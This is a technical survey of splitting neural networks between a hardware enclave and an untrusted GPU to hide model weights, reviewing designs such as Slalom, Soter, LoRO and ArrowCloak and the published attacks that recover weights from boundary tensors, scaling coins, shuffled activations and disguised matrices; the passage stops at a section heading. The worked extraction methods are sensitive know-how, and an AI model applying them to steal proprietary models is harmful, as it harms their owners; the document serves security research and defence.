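# Keeping activation functions and their adjacent linear layers together in the enclave when a neural network is split with an untrusted accelerator

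## How a network is split between an enclave and an untrusted accelerator

A trained neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights, which a company pays to produce through training. Once the company ships the network to a phone, a car or a customer's workstation, the owner of that machine can copy the weights out of memory. One way to protect them is split execution, which runs part of the network in an enclave, an area whose contents the hardware hides even from the machine's owner. The rest runs on the graphics chip (GPU) or neural chip (NPU) next to it, where the owner can read everything. The weights stay secret only if the part outside the enclave reveals nothing useful about them, so their secrecy depends heavily on where the designer splits the network.

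### What an enclave protects, and why whole models rarely run in one

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), isolates its code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes several types. Intel SGX sets aside a region inside one program's memory, AMD SEV and Intel TDX wrap a whole virtual machine, and Arm TrustZone runs a separate system beside the normal one. An enclave can also sign a statement of which code it is running, a step called remote attestation. In *SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022), the model arrives on the device encrypted, and the provider releases the key only after attestation succeeds.

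The obvious design runs the whole network inside the enclave, but this is slow. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports a slowdown of up to 50 times, a figure that recurs throughout the literature. It comes from *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), which compared a GPU with an SGX enclave running on a single processor thread. The figure therefore combines the enclave's overhead with the effect of not having a GPU, and it was measured on desktop hardware of the time, whose enclaves had 128 MB of protected memory. Shen and colleagues measured a similar delay, up to 36.1 times that of an unprotected GPU, for a system that keeps the entire model in SGX.

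A GPU with its own enclave would remove the need for a split. On NVIDIA's Hopper data-centre chips, the protected mode adds less than 7% overhead for most language-model queries, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). But in late 2026 NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* page for confidential containers lists only data-centre and server cards paired with server processors, and a reply in the company's forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* rules out the feature for that desktop machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that low-overhead enclaves have tended to give up resistance to physical attack, which matters when the attacker owns the machine.

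Splitting the network is therefore the normal arrangement on other people's hardware. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes it as the mainstream approach.

### Linear layers and activation functions

A linear layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W and adds a fixed list b:

z = Wx + b

In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. A convolution is the same operation with a restricted matrix. It slides one small set of weights across an image, and each output is a weighted sum of a few neighbouring pixels. If b is zero, doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs. Much of the cryptography in this field relies on these two properties.

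An activation function then acts on each number in z separately, giving a = σ(z). The linear layer's output z is called the pre-activation. ReLU, the most common activation function in image networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Language models usually use GELU or SiLU, which are smoother relatives of ReLU. Networks need the non-linear step because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one: W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x.

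In a convolutional network such as the image classifier VGG19, convolutions alternate with ReLUs. Every few layers, a pooling step shrinks the image by keeping the largest value in each small window. Three fully connected layers come at the end, and a softmax turns their scores into probabilities. Like activation functions, pooling and softmax hold no weights, and designers usually treat them the same way.

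Transformers, the networks behind language models, repeat one block many times. Text enters as a matrix X with one row per token (a word or a piece of one). In most recent models the block first normalises each row, rescaling its numbers to a standard size. Three linear layers then produce the queries Q = XW_Q, the keys K = XW_K and the values V = XW_V. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to one, which set how the rows of V are mixed. A fourth linear layer, the output projection, acts on the mixture, and the block adds its input back (the residual connection). The feed-forward part then normalises each row again, widens it with one linear layer, applies the activation function, narrows it with another linear layer and adds its own input back.

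*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts these steps by whether they use the owner's weights and whether they take up most of the computation. According to the paper, recent systems place them as follows.

| Step in a transformer block | Holds the owner's weights? | Usual place |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value and output projections | Yes | Accelerator |
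| Feed-forward linear layers | Yes | Accelerator |
| Attention products (Q with K, shares with V) | No | Accelerator |
| Softmax | No | Enclave |
| Normalisation | A few scale factors | Enclave |
| Activation function | No | Enclave |
| Residual addition | No | Enclave |

A transformer block has an activation function in the narrow sense at only one point, in the middle of the feed-forward block. When people talk about keeping "the non-linear layers" of a language model in the enclave, they mean those in the lower four rows of the table.

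### Why designers cut by layer type

Convolutions take 93.5% of the computation in VGG19, by Shen and colleagues' count. Tramèr and Boneh found that the non-linear steps take about 1.5% in the slightly smaller VGG16 on one processor thread. An enclave that handles only the non-linear steps therefore does very little of the computation, and the GPU does nearly all the work it is suited to.

Linear layers also suit outsourcing because of their linearity. The enclave can add random numbers to an input, let the GPU multiply the sum by W, and then subtract the random numbers' contribution. It can also check the GPU's answer with much less computation than the multiplication takes. Tramèr and Boneh use both techniques and note that non-linear steps are hard to outsource with the same guarantees.

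Activation functions also take up almost no room in the enclave, because they carry no weights. This is a drawback for secrecy, though, since the enclave protects functions that anyone could find in a textbook while the valuable weight matrices go to the untrusted accelerator.

In the simplest version of such a split, the GPU computes z₁ = W₁x + b₁ and passes z₁ into the enclave. The enclave computes a₁ = σ(z₁) and passes a₁ back. The GPU then computes z₂ = W₂a₁ + b₂, and so on to the last layer. Each transfer is called a crossing, and any array of numbers transferred is a boundary tensor, which the machine's owner can record. In this version, every pre-activation and every activation is a boundary tensor. The traffic is heavy, with a single VGG16 inference in Tramèr and Boneh's system moving more than 50 MB between the two sides.

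### Whose secret the split protects

Tramèr and Boneh introduced this division of labour in Slalom to solve a different problem, in which a client sends private data to a cloud server that the client does not trust. The enclave on the server hides the data from the server's operator and checks that the GPU computed correctly. The weights are unencrypted on the GPU, and Tramèr and Boneh state that Slalom is not designed to hide them from it. This exposure does no harm if the operator owns the model.

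On a phone, the person who supplies the input also owns the GPU, and the weights must be kept secret from that person. The same design doesn't protect the weights there, because it adds random numbers to the input but leaves the weight matrix exposed.

Slalom masked activations and verified results, and later systems adapted its split to keep models confidential (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*). In a table by Li and colleagues, Slalom, Origami, Serdab and DarKnight protect a user's input from a server, while DarkneTZ, Magnitude and ShadowNet protect a model from the owner of the device. Diagrams of the two kinds of design look alike, so it is easy to cite a design that protects inputs as evidence for one that protects models.

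Zhang and colleagues left Slalom and DarKnight out of their tests because neither can defend a model against theft. They did test how well Serdab protects weights, although according to Shen and colleagues, Serdab assumes a trusted cloud and is meant to keep users' data private. A poor score in that test therefore does not show that Serdab fails at its intended purpose.

Recent enclave work for both servers and phones includes systems that protect users' data but don't defend weights against a device's owner. *SpliTEE* (2026) hides a user's prompt from the company that hosts a language model, and the weights are safe from the user because they never leave the company's server. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) announced AISeal, a Google enclave for phones that protects the user's personal data from a compromised operating system. The paper leaves running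 foundation models inside AISeal to "future integrations".

### What the attacker can do

From here on, the secret is the weights and the attacker is the device owner. Zhou and colleagues assume that this attacker fully controls the device outside the enclave and can record every boundary tensor and everything the accelerator derives from it. The owner can also run the model on any input. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can work out the model's layer structure, or an equivalent one, from the exposed part and from the model's answers. Most private models start as a public model that a company trains further on its own data, so the attacker usually has a closely related model to compare with the target.

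Papers differ on whether the attacker interferes with the computation. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who follows the protocol and only watches, while Shen and colleagues allow tampering with anything outside the enclave. Tampering can also reveal information. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who slightly changes the GPU's output, observes how the enclave's reply changes, and gradually infers what is inside the enclave.

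Two common assumptions work in the defender's favour. The first is that the attacker can make only a limited number of queries. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker collect labelled answers amounting to less than 1% of the original training data. The split itself doesn't enforce that cap, so a phone's owner can run the model many more times unless the enclave limits queries. The second assumption is that the enclave is secure. All of these papers exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from timing or memory access patterns. Li and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, arguing that they take more effort than the model may be worth. That is probably right for a small image classifier, but less obvious for an expensive language model.

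A split usually aims only to ensure that the boundary tensors and exposed weights leave an attacker no better off than if the whole network ran in the enclave and the device returned only final answers. Even then, the attacker could query the device many times and train an imitation, called a surrogate model, on the replies. That surrogate's performance is the black-box baseline, which Zhang and colleagues treat as the best protection any split can offer. In their version, the device returns only a label, without the model's confidence, as did all 24 Android apps they checked by hand. In their tests, an attacker who could see the entire model reached 4.24 times the baseline's accuracy, which leaves a wide range between the baseline and full exposure where a design could fall.

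Shen and colleagues borrow a stricter aim from cryptography, that an attacker with bounded computing power should learn nothing significant about the weights from any data it observes. A design can meet the baseline in experiments and still miss this standard, because experiments test only the attacks that researchers have thought of.

### Where designers have drawn the boundary

Zhang and colleagues sorted ten published systems into five families and tested one from each, using the settings below. None of the five tested systems came close to the black-box baseline.

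- **Last layers.** DarkneTZ encloses the final classification layer.
- **First layers.** Serdab encloses the first four.
- **Largest weights.** Magnitude encloses the 1% of weights with the greatest absolute value, along with the ReLU layers.
- **Random layers.** SOTER encloses a random 20% of layers and multiplies the weights of the others by a secret number.
- **Activation functions only.** ShadowNet encloses every ReLU, sends every convolution outside, and disguises the weights before they go.

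DarkneTZ and Serdab each cut the network once, so a single boundary tensor passes between the two sides during an inference. The other three cut it in many places. Li and colleagues observe that single cuts dominated before 2021 and that designers have since moved to many. In their explanation, masks and lightweight checks work only on linear layers, so a designer who wants either has to separate the linear layers from everything else. This lets the owner of the device record what crosses at every cut.

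## Why an enclave that holds only activation functions exposes the weights

An enclave that holds only activation functions leaves every linear layer, and so nearly every weight, to the GPU. In Slalom, which introduced this split, the weights sit on the GPU in the clear. Later designs hide the weights on the GPU, but the linear layers' inputs and outputs may still pass between the enclave and the GPU, and the GPU's owner can calculate the weights by recording enough of these inputs and outputs.

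### Slalom: protected inputs, exposed weights

Slalom hides each layer's input x by adding random numbers r. The enclave computes Wr ahead of time so that it can later remove the effect of r with little computation. The GPU returns W(x + r), and the enclave subtracts Wr to get Wx. Every layer gets fresh random numbers.

Before using the GPU's answer y for a layer with weights W and input x, the enclave checks it with Freivalds' algorithm. It keeps a secret random list s and computes the product sW in advance. If y is correct, s times y equals sW times x. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the check takes about 2,000 multiplications, while computing the layer takes a million. Slalom runs the check twice per layer, so a GPU that cheats somewhere in a 50-layer network escapes detection less than once in 22 billion attempts. Compared with running everything in the enclave, Slalom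 raises throughput 6 to 20 times with the check alone, and 4 to 11 times when it also hides the inputs.

Keeping only the activation functions in the enclave does not hide the weights W, which stay readable in GPU memory. Tramèr and Boneh promise that a remote client learns nothing about a server's model beyond its outputs, but that guarantee no longer holds if the client owns the GPU.

### Calculating weights from inputs and outputs

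Suppose the designer hides W, but the layer's true input x and true output z still appear outside the enclave. This would happen, for example, if the enclave ran one linear layer and the GPU ran the steps before and after it.

Each output is a weighted sum of the layer's d inputs plus a constant, so it has d + 1 unknowns. The owner knows x and z, so each run gives one linear equation in those unknowns. Solving for them takes d + 1 runs whose input vectors are affinely independent, meaning that none lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others.

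To solve the equations, the owner takes one input x₀ as a reference and subtracts its output from the rest:

zₖ − z₀ = W(xₖ − x₀), for k = 1, …, d

The constant b cancels. If ΔX is the matrix whose columns are the input differences, and ΔZ holds the matching output differences, then

W = ΔZ · ΔX⁻¹ and b = z₀ − Wx₀

Affine independence guarantees that the inverse exists. With fewer than d + 1 inputs, some other W and b would also fit every observation.

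Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose hidden parameters are W = [[2, −1], [0.5, 3]] and b = (1, −2). Three inputs are enough:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, −2) |
| (1, 0) | (3, −1.5) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The first output is b. Subtracting b from the second output gives (2, 0.5), the first column of W, and subtracting b from the third gives (−1, 3), the second column.

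The number of runs needed to recover the weights depends only on how many inputs the layer has, because each run gives one equation for every output. The widening layer in the feed-forward part of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. Its 2.4 million weights can be computed from 769 suitable input vectors. A transformer applies the layer to each token separately, so a single long prompt can supply hundreds of these vectors.

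An enclave that computes the activation function can keep z inside and release only σ(z), which the next linear layer needs. This gives little protection with ReLU, because a positive output equals the pre-activation. A zero shows only that the pre-activation was zero or negative, so the owner discards it and tries other inputs. In the example, the three inputs now produce (1, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1), which are not enough to solve for W and b. Adding the inputs (1, 1) and (0, 2) produces (2, 1.5) and (0, 4). Each output then has three positive readings, and the owner can solve for W and b as before. GELU and SiLU are no safer in this respect, since each positive output corresponds to exactly one pre-activation.

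Convolutions need even fewer runs, because a filter applies the same weights at every position in the image. A 3×3 filter over 64 channels (the stacked maps of numbers that represent the image at that stage) has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights and one constant, so there are 577 unknowns. If its output map measures 56×56, one image gives 3,136 equations, more than five times the number of unknowns. All the filters in the layer read the same patches, so one image may be enough for the whole layer. Neighbouring patches overlap and often look alike, which makes some of the equations nearly redundant, but the owner can run a few more images.

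The advantage shrinks in later layers, which have smaller maps and more channels. Near the end of VGG16, a 3×3 filter covers 512 channels and produces a 14×14 map, so solving for its 4,609 unknowns takes at least 24 images. The fully connected layer that follows has 25,088 inputs and requires at least 25,089 images. That is still a small number for an attacker who has the device at home and can query it without limit.

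### Injecting inputs and only watching

An owner who can inject inputs can make sure that they are independent. For the first layer, the owner just chooses what to feed the model. Deeper in the network, the owner replaces a tensor on its way into the enclave. If the enclave runs a linear layer by itself, the owner can send it all zeros and then a 1 in each position in turn, with zeros elsewhere, as in the table above. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* assumes an owner who can intercept and modify everything that passes between the enclave and the GPU.

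Integrity checks meant to catch such changes can fail. Soter's enclave mixes test inputs, whose answers it already knows, into the real traffic. It builds each test by combining ten stored inputs with random coefficients, so all the tests lie in the same ten-dimensional space. According to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, an owner can work out that space, recognise the tests, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else.

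An owner who only watches, as Zhou and colleagues assume, is limited to the activations the model produces. These may vary in fewer dimensions than the layer has inputs. Suppose the recorded inputs in the two-input example are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), with outputs (1, −2), (2, 1.5) and (3, 5). These inputs lie on a line, so the owner learns that the weights in the two rows of W sum to 1 and 3.5, respectively, but not what the individual weights are.

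The usual numerical method, the pseudo-inverse, returns the smallest weights that fit, here [[0.5, 0.5], [1.75, 1.75]]. All four weights are wrong, but the copy still gives the correct output for every input whose two entries are equal. For the input (1, 0), it gives (1.5, −0.25) instead of (3, −1.5).

In general, the recordings determine what W does only within the span of the differences between the recorded inputs. That can be enough for an attacker who wants a copy that behaves like the original on similar inputs, because such inputs rarely leave the span. Sometimes no input ever leaves it. For example, many transformers use LayerNorm, a form of normalisation that subtracts each row's average. The rows that reach the next linear layer therefore always lie in a space with one dimension fewer than they have entries, and what the weights do outside that space never affects an answer. The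 missing part matters more to an attacker who wants to retrain the copy for a different task.

In practice, the watcher owns the device and can choose any prompt or picture without breaking the protocol. Varied inputs usually produce varied activations in deeper layers, so injecting values mostly reduces the number of queries needed and reaches directions that ordinary inputs don't.

Rounding makes the solution less accurate, but usually not by enough to protect the weights. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and solving the equations can magnify the resulting errors, especially when the recorded inputs are nearly the same. The attacker can compensate by collecting more equations than unknowns, finding the best fit and ignoring directions in which the inputs barely vary. Finding the best fit is easy because numbers in ordinary network arithmetic do not wrap around after reaching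 a maximum, and Tramèr and Boneh choose a finite field large enough to prevent wrapping. Some modern encryption is based on solving noisy linear equations, a problem called learning with errors, but *NoMod* (2025) explains that this problem uses arithmetic over a finite field, where numbers do wrap around, and that even there the equations are easy to solve without noise. Rounding can even help the attacker. Slalom stores weights as multiples of 1/256, so an attacker whose estimate is off by less than 1/512 can recover the exact weight by rounding to the nearest multiple.

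### Soter's secret multiplier

Soter is designed to hide a layer's weights from the GPU that computes with them. Before sending a layer to the GPU, the enclave multiplies all the layer's weights by a secret random number μ, which Shen and colleagues call a blinding coin. Because the layer is linear, the enclave can divide the GPU's result by μ to get the true output.

Shen and colleagues themselves point out how this can leak the scaling factor μ. Suppose the GPU runs a linear layer and the enclave runs the ReLU after it. The GPU returns y₁ = X(μW), and the enclave releases ReLU(y₁/μ). ReLU sets negative values to zero but leaves positive ones unchanged, so dividing an entry of y₁ by the matching positive entry of the released tensor gives μ.

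When μ = 4 and the input is (1, 1), the GPU returns (8, 6) for the layer from the earlier example, with its constants also scaled. The enclave releases (2, 1.5). The owner divides 8 by 2 to get 4, then divides the exposed matrix by 4 to recover W. The owner needs only one positive number from one inference and doesn't have to solve a system of equations.

Shen and colleagues' repair assigns a coin to every operator, including those that run inside the enclave. The GPU now returns y₁ = μ₁XW, and the enclave releases y₂ = μ₂ · ReLU(XW). Dividing y₂ by y₁ gives only μ₂/μ₁. (They write that the attacker observes the product of the coins, but by their formulas it is the quotient.) Neither the product nor the quotient alone is enough to determine both coins. When the GPU returns the next layer's result, the enclave removes both μ₂ and that layer's coin.

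Soter also replaces each coin after n² inferences, where n is the size of the layer's weight matrix. For n = 768, that is 589,824 inferences. Shen and colleagues take this limit from the theory of the Hill cipher, a 1929 scheme that encrypts blocks of n letters by multiplying them by a secret n × n matrix.

The comparison with the Hill cipher doesn't justify waiting hundreds of thousands of inferences before changing the coin. A Hill key has n² entries, but each known pair of original and encrypted blocks gives n equations, so about n suitable pairs reveal the key. Soter's secret for a layer is a single number, and one pair is enough to find it, as the ReLU example shows. The repair therefore works only if the owner never sees the same value both with and without its coin.

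The repair also works only if hiding the overall size of the weights is enough. Every refreshed version is a multiple of the same matrix, so the ratio between any two weights stays the same. An owner who has a related public model can estimate the multiplier by comparing the sizes of the two models' weights.

Shen and colleagues tested Soter against model stealing and found that it protected the model about as well as putting the whole model in the enclave. The attacker trained a substitute on the system's answers and started all unknown parameters from random values. This is a fair test of what the answers reveal, but it doesn't cover an owner who starts from the scaled matrices on the GPU.

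### Shuffling the activations does not stop the algebra

Another defence shuffles the activations before revealing them. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that breaks this defence in a setting that uses cryptography instead of an enclave. There, a company's server holds the weights, a client holds the prompt, and encrypted computation hides each from the other. The non-linear steps account for 75% to 90% of the delay, so several systems let the client compute them on unencrypted activations, which makes inference tens of times faster.

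This puts the client in much the same position as the owner of a phone. Both can see a linear layer's inputs and outputs, although the client runs the activation functions and the phone owner's GPU runs the linear layers.

The server shuffles each list of activations into a fresh random order before revealing it, to prevent the client from solving for the weights. The client can still apply the activation function because it treats each entry separately, and the two sides restore the order afterwards. A list of 100 entries has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026), a paper on recovering users' text from shuffled data, notes that the designers of two such defences, PermLLM and KV-Cloak, cite the number of possible orders as a barrier to brute-force recovery.

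Li and colleagues match entries by value instead of guessing the order. Shuffling changes the positions of the numbers but not their values, so an attacker can match two shuffled versions of nearly the same list. If one run gives (0.87, 0.31, −1.20) and another gives (−1.19, 0.86, 0.31), then 0.87 pairs with 0.86, 0.31 with 0.31, and −1.20 with −1.19. For long lists, a standard algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total squared difference.

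The lists have to be similar enough to match, but different enough to provide new equations. Small differences are hard to produce with text, because a client can't change a token by a tiny amount. But the cryptographic protocol introduces them when it cuts numbers back to a fixed precision after multiplying, which adds a random error in the last binary digit. In one widely used framework, the error is 2⁻¹⁸ by default, or about four millionths.

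The attack then goes as follows:

1. The client sends the same prompt thousands of times and records the shuffled activations at every layer.
2. For each layer, the client picks one run and rearranges the lists from all the others to match its order.
3. The client solves the linear system for each layer's weights.

The rows and columns of the recovered matrices are in an unknown order, but the assembled network still computes the same function as the original because the order of each layer's outputs matches the order of the next layer's inputs.

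Li and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and Pythia-70m. In the feed-forward layers they examined, the matching misplaced at most four entries per list on average at the default precision. Inputs this similar make the equations very sensitive to numerical error, so they used 16 times as many queries as the model's largest layer dimension, or 32,768 for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2. The estimated cost at commercial prices was less than a dollar per model. In most cases, the recovered weights differed from the originals by 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² in the L1 norm, which is based on absolute errors.

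They also measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

| Version of the model | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Recovered | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Recovered and fine-tuned | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The small errors in the weights added up to clearly worse models, especially for GPT-2, but at most six minutes of further training brought both copies close to the originals.

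Both models are tiny by current standards, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that recovery becomes less accurate as models grow. The attack is also incomplete against systems that keep the attention products encrypted, where the client can recover only combinations of matrices. Errors for the value and output projections stayed below 0.004 for Pythia-70m and 0.14 for GPT-2. The combined query and key matrix has 589,824 (768²) unknowns per attention head in GPT-2, and Li and colleagues leave recovering it for future work.

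They did not attack an enclave, so applying some of this to enclaves is an inference. The matching and the algebra should work unchanged, since they require only the values on both sides of a linear layer. If an enclave uses the same order every time, the owner can skip the matching.

The random errors that help the attack come from the cryptographic protocol, and an enclave paired with a GPU has no equivalent. Repeating a prompt there gives the same or almost the same activations, which are easy to match but add little or no new information. The owner would need another source of small differences, such as slight changes to the pixels for an image network. For a language model, an owner who can tamper with the tensors could add the differences directly. Li and colleagues excluded tampering from their own attack because the protocols they studied assume that both sides follow the rules, and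 they note that it would make the attack trivial.

Li and colleagues also propose a defence but don't test it. If the two sides also compute LayerNorm under encryption, the client no longer sees both the input and the output of any linear layer in the transformer, which they argue makes recovering the weights impossible. The usual enclave split already runs LayerNorm inside the enclave, but this doesn't have the same effect because the enclave then hands the result to the GPU as the next layer's input. To keep that input secret, the enclave has to mask it or run the next linear layer itself.

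## Disguising the linear layers that stay outside

An enclave can leave a linear layer on the GPU and hide only its weights. It applies a secret transformation to the weight matrix, the GPU computes with the disguised matrix, and the enclave corrects the result. Soter's secret multiplier is a simple disguise of this kind. *MirageNet* (2026) proposes a more elaborate one and describes the goal, which is that even a device owner who sees everything on the GPU must resort to black-box extraction. Most disguises that researchers have attacked fail to meet this goal when the attacker has the public model from which the private one was trained.

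### What a disguise has to do

In this section, the inputs to a layer are the rows of a matrix X, as in the transformer formulas earlier. The layer computes XW, where each column of W holds the weights for one output.

Zhou and colleagues define a disguise as a pair of operations. O turns W into the matrix that the GPU receives, and R turns the GPU's result into the true output. For every X,

R(X · O(W)) = XW

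O and R together must take far less work than computing XW, or the enclave gains nothing by using the GPU. The disguise must also resist attempts to steal the model. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, an attack succeeds if the stolen copy's accuracy comes within five percentage points of the original's.

The obvious disguise, adding a matrix N of random numbers to W, hides W well but leaves the enclave too much work. The GPU returns X(W + N), so the enclave has to compute XN and subtract it. N is the same size as W, so computing XN takes as many multiplications as computing XW. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, that is 589,824 for each row of X. The enclave can't compute XN in advance, as it can with Slalom's correction for masked inputs, because XN depends on the input.

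Masking whole weight matrices may be feasible with far more hardware. *Maverick* (2026) reports a test of MOSAIC, a data-centre system that sends a model's linear operations to untrusted GPUs with masked weights. The masked weights took up about 290 GB, so MOSAIC needed three untrusted GPUs alongside a trusted GPU, which a phone does not have.

An owner who has a layer's true inputs and outputs can solve for W even if the weights are perfectly disguised, so the activations need masks too. The attacks below start from the disguised matrices, so they can work even if the activation masks are unbroken.

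### Four disguises that are cheap to undo

Zhou and colleagues found that seven published schemes use just four building blocks, each with enough structure for the enclave to undo it with little computation. In the table, X has m rows and W is an n × n matrix. The times come from their prototype, for a 768 × 768 layer and 768 rows of input.

| Building block | What the GPU holds | Enclave's work to undo it | Time to undo | What stays visible |
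|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column permutation | WΠ, with the columns in a secret order | Put the result's columns back in order | 4.1 ms | Every column |
| Column scaling | WD, with each column multiplied by its own secret number | mn divisions | 0.9 ms | The direction of every column |
| Sparse mask | W + S, where S is almost all zeros | Subtract XS: m multiplications per nonzero entry | 7.4 ms | Almost every weight |
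| Low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ, where A and B have only r columns | Subtract (XA)Bᵀ: about 2mnr multiplications | 3.1 ms for r = 1, 9.5 ms for r = 4 | Everything outside r directions |

The GPU's multiplication took about 0.25 ms, so each of these corrections takes longer in the enclave than the whole layer takes on the GPU. The corrections save time only compared with running the layer inside the enclave.

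The low-rank mask ABᵀ looks most like the dense mask because it can change every weight. But its columns are all combinations of the same r columns of A, so the enclave can first compute XA, which has only r numbers per row, and then multiply the result by Bᵀ to get the full correction. For n = 768 and r = 2, this takes 3,072 multiplications per row instead of 589,824.

Published schemes use the blocks as follows:

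- **Permutation:** TransLinkGuard, a scheme for transformers, uses different secret orders in adjacent layers.
- **Scaling:** Soter uses one number for the whole matrix. TSQP, a scheme for networks with low-precision weights, combines scaling with a version of the model trained to look different from the original.
- **Sparse mask:** NNSplitter alters about 0.002% of the weights and keeps the originals in the enclave. Magnitude does something similar with the largest 1%.
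- **Low-rank mask:** LoRO generates its masks from small factors and changes them between inferences.
- **Several blocks:** ArrowCloak combines scaling, permutation and a low-rank mask. ShadowNet, which Zhou and colleagues discuss separately, permutes and scales convolution filters. It also adds a dense mask, but to keep the correction cheap it exposes part of the mask information to the GPU.

Stacking more of the same blocks doesn't create a new kind of disguise. Two permutations in a row are equivalent to one, two scalings are equivalent to one, and the sum of two low-rank masks is another low-rank mask. Zhou and colleagues prove that any efficient combination of the four can be written as

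(W + S + L) D Π

where L is the low-rank mask. An attack that works on this general form therefore threatens all of the combinations.

### Columns that still point the same way

A company that fine-tunes a public model usually changes each weight only slightly, so the columns of its private matrix point in nearly the same directions as those of the public matrix. Permutation changes the order of the columns and scaling changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions.

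The small layer from the previous section has private weight columns (2, −1) and (0.5, 3). In this example, the corresponding columns in the public model are (1.9, −1.1) and (0.6, 2.8). The enclave multiplies the first private column by 3 and the second by 10, then swaps them, so the GPU holds (5, 30) and (6, −3).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The exposed column (6, −3) has a similarity of 0.998 to the first public column and −0.25 to the second, so it must be the disguised version of the first. It is about 3.06 times as long as that public column, and dividing it by 3.06 gives (1.96, −0.98), close to the private column (2, −1). In a real layer, columns have hundreds of entries and unrelated columns are usually almost perpendicular, so the right match is even easier to identify.

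Zhang and colleagues recovered about 95% of ShadowNet's disguised weights with the help of a public model. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) then used the resemblance to build a general attack called ArrowMatch. In tests on four language models, seven datasets and five disguises, it recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy, and the stolen models performed about as well as if the weights had been unprotected.

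In *LoRO*, Xiong, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a related statistical weakness in earlier schemes and proposed low-rank masks to fix it. In their own tests, relative model-stealing accuracy was 0.94 for LoRO, compared with at least 3.37 for earlier schemes. Inference took 1.49 times as long as normal, compared with 112 times when the whole model ran in the enclave. LoRO's mask changes the columns' directions, so matching them directly against the public model no longer works.

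### ArrowCloak and its shared direction

*Game of Arrows* also proposed a disguise to defeat ArrowMatch. ArrowCloak picks one secret direction v for each weight matrix, and replaces each column w with

p·w + q·v

where p and q are secret numbers that differ from column to column. It then shuffles the columns. To undo the mask, the enclave needs only the product Xv, which is a single number per row of X. Wang and colleagues report that ArrowCloak increased the distance between disguised and public directions more than 900-fold and was 6.5 times better than earlier schemes at resisting ArrowMatch.

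Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights is as hard as learning with errors, the noisy-equation problem behind some modern encryption. Liu and colleagues found that this argument fails. A proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors, but Wang and colleagues only rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to resemble a learning-with-errors equation. Their rounding also introduced an extra factor that the equation doesn't account for, and the quantities that should be independent and random all derive from the same weights.

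A scheme can be secure even if its proof fails, so Liu and colleagues also built an attack, ArrowRevelio. ArrowCloak shifts every column along the same line, and the attack exploits this. Across hundreds of columns, that line dominates the variation, so a standard decomposition of the disguised matrix reveals it. The attacker then ignores that direction in both the disguised and the public columns. This leaves a permuted and scaled matrix, which the attacker can match to the public one much as ArrowMatch does. The public columns also help the attacker estimate p and the size of the mask on each column.

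Unlike ArrowMatch, the attack requires no queries to the protected model and no training data. On BERT-base, a small language model, it took about 12 seconds. Across six combinations of model and task, it restored 99.92% to 100% of columns to their correct positions. The three recovered classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points. The copies of two image generators matched the originals less closely. In one set of examples, their images had the same main subjects but differed in details.

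One of the attack's two main conditions is that the mask must be strong enough to stand out from the weights. It was in every layer that Liu and colleagues measured, and their estimate of the shared direction was never off by more than 0.032 degrees. A weaker mask would be harder to find, but it would also change the columns' directions less, leaving more of the resemblance that ArrowMatch uses.

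The attacker must also have the right public model. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover a fine-tuned GPT-2 using an independently trained GPT-2, they placed only 0.09% of the columns correctly. The copy's accuracy was 51.83% on a task with two possible answers, about the same as guessing. This result doesn't establish how well ArrowCloak protects a model trained from scratch. This requirement doesn't protect a company that fine-tuned a public model, because an attacker can try the public candidates and see which one produces clear matches.

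A designer could use more than one shared direction. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-base with a task that sorts film reviews into positive and negative:

| Shared mask directions | Copy agrees with the original | Enclave's correction work, compared with running the protected layers itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
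| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 directions, the copy is no better than chance, but the enclave does as much arithmetic as it would by running the layers itself. The same problem rules out the dense mask. The work figures are operation counts, so actual times would depend on the hardware. At 512 directions, the attack still placed 99.98% of the columns correctly, but it failed because too much of each column lay in the masked directions to be reconstructed.

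### Collapse and the problem with changing the disguise

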